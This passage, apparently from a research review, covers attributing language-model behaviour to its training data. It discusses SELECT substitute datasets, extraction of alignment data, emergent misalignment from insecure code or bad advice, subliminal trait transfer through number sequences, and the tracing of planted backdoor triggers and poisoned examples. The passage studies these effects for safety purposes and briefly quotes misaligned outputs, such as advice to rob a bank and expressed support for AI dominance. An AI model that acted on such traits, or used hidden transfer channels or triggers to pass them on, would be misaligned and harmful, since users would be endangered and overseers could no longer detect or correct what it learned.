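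Redundancy made a large difference. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the documents with the best individual matches reached 48.0% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on random documents. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) also reports that accounting for redundancy works better than ranking examples one at a time for choosing fine-tuning data.

### Results on three classification tasks

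Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. AG News has news stories in four topics, DBPedia has encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and IMDB has positive and negative film reviews. The candidates were 10,000 Wikipedia passages, from which each method chose 1,000. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models, in percent:

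| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 25.0 | 7.1 | 50.0 |
| Top matches | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| Top matches, equal numbers per class | 61.2 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| Random text | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| True data (10,000 examples) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random text and the true data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. The IMDB result is weaker than it looks because the retrained model's loss was 0.71, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always gives both answers a probability of 50%.

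The final model also labelled the random text, and on AG News, training on that text with those labels raised accuracy from 25% to 65.6%. SELECT added another 14 points. Training on a model's labels is a form of knowledge distillation, which passes on information about the original task whatever the text is. The experiment therefore shows that Wikipedia passages labelled by the final model can reproduce much of a news classifier's accuracy, but not that the passages could do so alone.

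The comparison with the true data is also uneven, because the final model had ten times as many examples. A separate set of runs allows a fairer one. Morris and colleagues used SELECT to choose 1,000 examples from several sources, including the dataset that the final model had learned from:

| Source of the 1,000 examples | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own dataset | 81.8 | 60.3 | 75.6 |
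| Wikipedia passages | 79.2 | 59.4 | 64.8 |
| Web passages | 74.4 | 48.9 | 67.1 |
| Newsgroup posts | 69.9 | 19.4 | 63.7 |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 36.3 | 11.3 | 67.5 |

For AG News, encyclopedia passages did almost as well as real news stories. They also did almost as well as the real data for DBPedia, as expected, since DBPedia's text comes from Wikipedia. For IMDB, real reviews were clearly better than anything else, probably because encyclopedias and web pages contain fewer strong opinions. Film reviews were close to useless for DBPedia, whose categories include companies, plants and villages. A substitute can therefore come from a different kind of source, but it has to cover the distinctions that the model learned.

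### Similar text and similar effects

The plain-text experiment needs no labels. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, then selected substitute passages from Wikipedia. In one passage of their paper, the two sources are swapped. They then measured perplexity, where lower is better.

They also measured how much the selected text resembled the true text. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the optimal transport distance, which is roughly the average distance between passages in the two sets when they are paired up as closely as possible. The results for 1,000 passages were:

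| Passages chosen | Perplexity, 3B | Distance, 3B | Perplexity, 1B | Distance, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.31 | 1.331 | 4.15 | 1.331 |
| Top matches | 9.93 | 1.329 | 20.97 | 1.331 |
| Least likely according to the model | 36.01 | 1.330 | 46.26 | 1.331 |
| Most likely according to the model | 2.76 | 1.331 | 2.63 | 1.330 |
| SELECT | 2.30 | 1.329 | 2.61 | 1.329 |
| True data | 2.01 | – | 2.15 | – |

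For the 3B model, perplexity ranged from 2.30 to 36.01, while the distance from the true text stayed between 1.329 and 1.331. SELECT and the top matches had the same distance, but SELECT produced a model almost as good as the original and the top matches did much worse than random text. The share of vocabulary in common also hardly changed.

The distance may have been flat because every method drew from the same pool, and an average over 1,000 passages from one pool can't vary much. The measure may therefore have missed differences that matter for training. Morris and colleagues suggest instead that the public text already resembled the true text. That is possible but less likely, because the distance was too high to suggest a close resemblance. SELECT's distances on the classification tasks were lower, between 0.98 and 1.13. In a separate check, replacing selected examples with true ones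 reduced the distance to 0.685. It didn't reach zero because the researchers were comparing 1,000 examples with a larger set.

AG News gives better evidence because the distance varied there, and the set closest to the true data was not the most useful. Random text had a distance of 1.11 and SELECT's set 1.07. The closest set, at 1.06, consisted of the passages to which the model assigned the highest probability. A model trained on it reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for SELECT.

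On the 1B Llama model, choosing the most likely passages did almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61), even though it needs no gradients and no base model. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from avoiding garbled or unusual text. SELECT had a clear advantage on the 3B model, so the difference between the base and fine-tuned models seems to contain useful information, but how useful it is varies. The results also omit the base models' perplexity, so it is unclear how much training on the selected passages improved them.

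In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that different documents can have similar effects. They chose fine-tuning examples from a pool of about 197,000, once with last-layer gradients and once with LESS, an established method that uses gradients from throughout the model. For one Llama model, the two selections of 5,000 examples shared only about 360, compared with about 127 expected by chance.

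Even so, batches from the two selections pushed the model in related directions. After removing the direction common to the whole pool, the typical cosine similarity between them was 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two batches chosen by LESS and about zero between LESS and random batches. Across four models and five tasks, the two methods' test scores differed by 1.3 points on average, but this is limited evidence of similarity because last-layer selection differed from random selection by only 2.6 points. The researchers suggest that attribution may need more detailed gradients than data selection does.

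### Producing a behaviour and having caused it

A dataset can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without resembling the data that produced it. AG News is the clearest case. The developer trained the model on labelled news stories, but someone who saw only the 1,000 selected passages could reasonably infer the correct task and categories and still conclude that the training text came from an encyclopedia.

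This is because many sets of documents add up to nearly the same change. In the earlier example, A and C together move the parameters to (4, 4), but so would two documents that each move them by (2, 2), and you can't tell from the final position which pair the developer used. Similarly, suppose that fine-tuning on astronomy pages taught a model to give distances in kilometres, including the diameter of the Moon. Race results might teach the base model the same habit, so a search like SELECT might choose them even though the original training data contained none.

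Training the base model on a selected set is a causal test, which most of the substitutes in earlier sections have not had. It shows what effects the selected documents can have, but testing what the original documents did would require the secret data. Final-model-only attribution has a similar limit, since it measures how a finished model responds to more training.

Morris and colleagues report the retrained classifier's accuracy and loss, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. Explaining one odd answer would require that kind of agreement. They also retrained each model for 100 passes through the selected data and used a validation set to choose the best version. Someone without any of the original data might not have a validation set.

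SELECT could still lead to the original fine-tuning documents if they were in the public pool. To test this, Morris and colleagues mixed the original data with other text, varying its share of the pool from 10% to about 90%. As that share rose, the selected set became more useful and closer to the original data. They take this as a sign that someone could locate leaked data. However, a random selection would also improve as the share rose. A more convincing test would be whether original examples were more common in the selection than in the pool.

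### Recovering the mixture or the text itself

Later researchers have mostly applied the idea to other problems, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the SELECT experiments on larger models. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover the proportions of different kinds of data instead of finding documents. They fine-tuned BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on sets of 5,000 examples that mixed categories in known proportions, such as 40% sports and 10% business. They then measured how well sample texts from each category matched the direction from a blended model to the final one.

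A small network that converts these measurements into proportions had an average error of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. Using real intermediate versions instead of blended models raised the errors to 7.4 and 12.1 points. Huang and colleagues think this is because real training takes a noisier path. The better results with blended models support one of SELECT's less obvious steps, at least for short fine-tuning runs.

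A simpler method, which counts the sample texts that the final model predicts much better than the base model does, had errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points. These were not much larger than WARP's, and for BERT the simpler method beat the version of WARP that needs no training on known mixtures. WARP requires labelled samples from the same source as the secret data, and someone has to list the categories in advance. It could therefore estimate how much data from a listed category the developer used, but could not reveal a category that nobody had thought to list.

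*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) aims only to identify the subject area of the fine-tuning data from the fine-tuned model. It describes an earlier method, Delta Activations, which compares a model's internal responses to generic prompts before and after fine-tuning. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the changes clustered by subject. This suggests that broad information about the data can survive in models much larger than those Huang and colleagues tested.

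A substitute sometimes resembles the real data in both text and effect. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers of a conversation and let it write both the question and the answer. They compared a million generated texts with the model's 939,000 public fine-tuning examples and found many close matches. Training a base model on text generated this way recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

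Barbero and colleagues also found that the choice of similarity measure matters greatly. One generated maths problem had the same calculation and correct option as a real one, but different wrong options. Comparing characters gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, while comparing embeddings gave 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted. They compare each generated text with its closest real example, whereas Morris and colleagues used a distance averaged over whole sets, which a few near-copies would barely change.

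### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Morris and colleagues tested only short fine-tuning runs, with each text cut off at 64 tokens. Pretraining would be much harder to reproduce. It starts from random parameters, uses trillions of tokens, and changes the model so much that a straight line between the initial and final parameters may be a poor approximation of the path training took.

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from the original training runs of the Pythia models to estimate how much real training examples moved the parameters towards their final values. Literary text was better aligned with the final parameters early in training, while text about science and technology became better aligned later. A search for a substitute dataset that relied on gradients from early in training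 could therefore choose the wrong mixture.

A search for documents that move a model towards its final parameters would reject some of the real training data. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, almost every sampled example moved the model towards its final parameters during the first half of training, but 8% to 10% moved it away near the end.

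## Similar fine-tuning data that do and do not produce the same trait

SELECT looks for substitute documents by their effect on a model's parameters. A simpler approach is to write a new dataset that resembles the original in one respect, fine-tune the same model on it and see whether the same behaviour appears. Researchers have done this for emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, with opposite results. In emergent misalignment, datasets on quite different subjects make a model behave badly in much the same way, while in subliminal learning, datasets that a reader could not tell apart have very different effects.

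### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists support for AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny among the effects. Such a model can still refuse openly harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, so the misbehaviour isn't simply a loss of safety training.

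This dataset alone could not show whether the cause was the code, the security flaws or something more general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports the same result with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent, so fine-tuning had not merely broken it.

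Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same questions. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and all three types of answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, counting a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

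The correct answers produced no misalignment, but every set of wrong answers did, and the subtly wrong ones produced slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

Picking a substitute by its resemblance to the original text would give the wrong dataset here. Bad car advice and insecure code both cause the trait despite having hardly any words in common, while the correct car dataset can't substitute for the incorrect one, even though they contain exactly the same questions.

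Substitute datasets can identify the general kind of data responsible for a trait, but they don't predict exactly how a model trained on the original will behave. Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned overall than models trained on bad advice. They were also more likely to mention a desire for control, while the models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, 25% incorrect was enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, compared with 75% for code.

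### Which resemblance matters

Askin and colleagues studied what a substitute dataset has to share with the original. They built 12 harmful datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations.

Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. When tutoring in any subject, a model trained on harmful tutoring was much more misaligned than one trained on harmful critique. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. The weaker spread between tasks may help explain why the web documents about villains that Vetter and colleagues selected did not reliably cause misalignment, while questions and answers with the same content did.

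Language models wrote most of the harmful datasets after being prompted to be harmful, so the text might carry hidden traces of the prompt as well as harmful meaning, and those traces could explain all these results. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. Misalignment still emerged, although no harmful model had written any of the training text.

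In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the most upvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as expected if the meaning of the data matters, but the upvoted answers caused some too. Wang and colleagues also found that harmless human-written data made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned after only a few training steps. Part of the effect of human data may therefore come from disrupting the model, but the downvoted answers still had a larger effect than the upvoted ones.

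### A preference passed through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered subliminal learning with an experiment that works as follows:

1. Take a model and tell it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

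The student comes to prefer owls, but a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference does not. Both sets of training data are lists of numbers with no apparent connection to animals.

Identical fine-tuning data can have very different effects on different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a copy of the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same sequences with the same settings, named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

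The same thing can happen with a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model got better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the Nemotron family didn't, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. Under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error as the loss.

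Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + d the teacher's parameters, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To check whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

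d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless the two models respond identically to that input. The argument doesn't depend on the input being about owls.

The same J no longer describes both models when the student is built from a different model than the teacher. Suppose one parameter in the teacher's model makes both "owl" and the number 87 slightly more likely. A teacher with a preference for owls will then write 87 a little too often. A student built from the same model can match those numbers by raising the same parameter, which also gives it a preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the parameter that makes 87 more likely might have no effect on owls, or might make "dolphin" more likely instead.

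Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found evidence for something similar inside real models (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal state on average. This shift is called a steering vector because adding it to the internal state of an unprompted model can make the model behave as if it had received the prompt.

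Students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the numbers lost nearly all their effect on students. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. Adding an OLMo model's own version of the shift made that model worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same preference. The two models represented the same trait differently, and those representations had different side effects on numbers.

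### Transfer between different models

The theory shows that a shared starting point can be enough for subliminal learning, but not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models for which they could vary one condition at a time. They had to retrain two of the models because the public versions, which were supposed to have different starting parameters, turned out to have the same ones.

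They counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance would rarely put more than about 6% of runs in this group. The last column gives the median increase in probability among those runs, in percentage points:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | |
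| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting parameters, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting parameters, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
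| **Between Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually weakly. These medians overstate the effect because they leave out the runs that didn't beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to require long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Tang and colleagues then made a substitute for the teacher's numbers by counting how often each number came first in the teacher's replies and filling new sequences with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect for Pythia, but only 5% to 36% for OLMo. In earlier work on larger models, including GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, even though the overall counts stayed the same.

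A substitute for the bad advice can use completely different wording if it preserves the meaning, but a substitute for the numbers has to preserve the statistical traces that affect the particular student model. In Pythia, many of these traces are simple frequencies that anyone could count if they knew to look. In the larger models, they seem to depend on the order of the numbers, and no one can yet write a replacement by hand.

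Prose written by a teacher model falls somewhere in between. Tang and colleagues report that two other groups have found that preferences can pass between model families through filtered natural-language text. Such text can carry more meaning than numbers can, and filtering out direct mentions of a trait does not necessarily remove everything related to it.

Some training methods leave no suspicious text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the words. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment still passed to a student that shared the teacher's base model, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's answers. With the teacher fixed, changing the text affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. An attribution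 method that scored only the documents would miss the teacher's influence.

### When the pretraining data can be left out

These researchers could compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the fine-tuning must have caused the difference between them. The researchers therefore didn't search the trillions of tokens of pretraining data for an explanation, because they only needed to examine a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

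Training a second copy of the model on a control dataset, with correct answers to the same questions, narrows the cause further by separating the effect of wrong answers from the effect of more training. A before-and-after comparison can't do this, because fine-tuning on any data changes a model.

The comparison explains only what fine-tuning changed. If a model gave the Moon's diameter in miles before fine-tuning and in kilometres afterwards, the fine-tuning data explain the new unit, but the model probably learned the Moon's size during pretraining. Likewise, a version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers to 7% of Wang and colleagues' test prompts before they fine-tuned it, so the fine-tuning data can't explain those answers.

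Wang and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, on the activity of GPT-4o while it read part of its own pretraining data. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then tested which could switch misalignment on and off. The feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect.

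To interpret this feature, they looked for the passages that activated it most in a substitute dataset of public web text and chat logs, which they had not used to train the autoencoder. The web passages were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. This is a reasonable way to find out what a feature represents, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned the feature from those passages or from others like them.

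### How much depends on the base model

Fine-tuning on insecure code may bring out a villainous character only if the model has already learned about such characters in pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar. They propose that models learn many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. If so, the same fine-tuning data should affect models differently when their pretraining differs.

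Turner and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice produced the trait in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. All three families probably trained on large amounts of similar web text, including plenty about villains. The results therefore show that the differences between those corpora don't matter much for this trait, but they don't show what would happen to a model that had never read about a villain.

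In the Pythia experiments on subliminal learning, changing only the order of the pretraining data reduced the median increase in the preference from 35.3 points to 6.0. Among students fine-tuned on numbers from the same well-trained teacher, those further along in pretraining generally picked up more of the preference. The same fine-tuning data can therefore produce a strong preference, a weak one or hardly any, depending on the student's pretraining.

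Blank and colleagues found similar differences between traits when they tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. If a steering vector could make the model prefer an animal, the model could generally also learn that preference from numbers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make the model prefer those animals, and it didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal responses to test questions before harmful fine-tuning, to see whether these responses predicted which questions the model would later answer badly. They explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions after fine-tuning. The starting model doesn't fully determine the pattern of bad answers, because different harmful datasets produce different patterns.

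Those recordings only correlate with the later answers. To test causation, Askin and colleagues changed the pretraining data of a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which the researchers arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". For a task that the model found hard, including more misaligned answers in pretraining made misalignment spread more widely after narrow fine-tuning. This is direct evidence for the objection, but an artificial language with arbitrary labels is very different from medical advice.

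The objection is right about how a model generalises, and it limits what someone can infer about other models, especially from individual examples. Paulo and colleagues found that the most damaging pieces of bad advice often differed between models, even though the datasets as a whole affected all of them. The objection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, since that claim concerns one starting model.

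### Scoring examples against a trait

Ordinary influence scores are hard to use for explaining a trait because they are calculated for one answer. If a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, a high-scoring training example may have contributed to either. *Under the Influence* addressed this by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer's loss with a measure of the trait itself.

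Let a be the model's internal state at one layer and v the direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The product v · a measures how strongly the trait is present. The score is then:

concept influence = −∇(v · a(query))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

The minus sign, which the paper's own formula omits, makes a positive score mean that training on the document strengthens the trait. This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score, so Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. The vector filter measures how strongly the trait is present in a training example. Projection difference subtracts its strength in the answer that the model would have given anyway. With invented numbers:

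| Training example | Trait in the example | Trait in the model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of a massacre | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Advice to stop taking medicine | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The vector filter ranks the text about the massacre above the medical advice because a massacre is a grim subject. Projection difference reverses the order because the model would not have given that advice before fine-tuning.

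The researchers tested these methods on Qwen and Llama models with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil or sycophantic it had become.

Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models clearly less evil in every case. Training only on the top 10% to 20% often made them more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Kowal and colleagues report that concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, although they claim only comparable performance in their abstract.

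The shortcuts worked well when the harm was visible in the text, as in bad medical advice. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, presumably because wrong answers aren't visibly evil. But scoring 1,000 examples took only 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 seconds with projection difference, compared with almost 20 minutes for either gradient method. Both shortcuts can also be run before any fine-tuning, like the GPT-2 scores described earlier.

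The vector filter did best in a test on real data. The test used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, in which 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The filter therefore made the model safer, but only slightly, since even the full dataset left the evil score at 2.3 out of 100.

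### Tracing planted examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also score examples through the model's internal state, but start from a particular bad answer and do not need to define a trait. Their method, representation gradient tracing or RepT, joins two lists of numbers for each example:

- the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the question
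- the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction in which the state would have to change to produce that answer

The influence score is the cosine similarity between the joined list for a training example and the joined list for the bad answer. It uses neither a curvature correction nor a gradient for each of the model's billions of parameters.

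The researchers planted bad examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and counted how many each method found. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful answers. In another, 5% of the examples began with the letters "TY", a trigger that changed the tone of the model's answer. Two more tests used 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na. Models trained without the planted examples almost never showed the backdoor or the factual errors, so the examples as a group did cause those behaviours. For Llama-3-8B, this is the percentage of planted examples in the top 100:

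| Method | Harmful answers | Trigger | Silver as Na | Canada as Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Influence function | 22.5 | 3.1 | 41.1 | 33.1 |
| LoGra | 7.5 | 4.7 | 44.6 | 30.5 |
| LESS | 45.3 | 4.9 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
| RepT | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 88.2 |

On the trigger test, the other methods did no better than chance. RepT was also much faster, taking 0.37 hours for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it still found 98.5% in the top 100.

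These results are impressive, but the tests suit the method. The planted examples closely resembled the test questions, and in the trigger test both began with "TY". A text search for those letters would also have found every planted example, but all six competing methods used gradients instead. Li and colleagues measured how many planted examples each method found, but not whether removing the top-ranked ones and retraining would fix the model.

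Emergent misalignment would be a harder test for RepT, because a question about making money looks nothing like a request for Python code. Number sequences would be harder still. If the frequencies of the numbers account for most of a preference, as they did in some Pythia models, then thousands of sequences each contribute a little, and there may be no small set of responsible examples to find by ranking.
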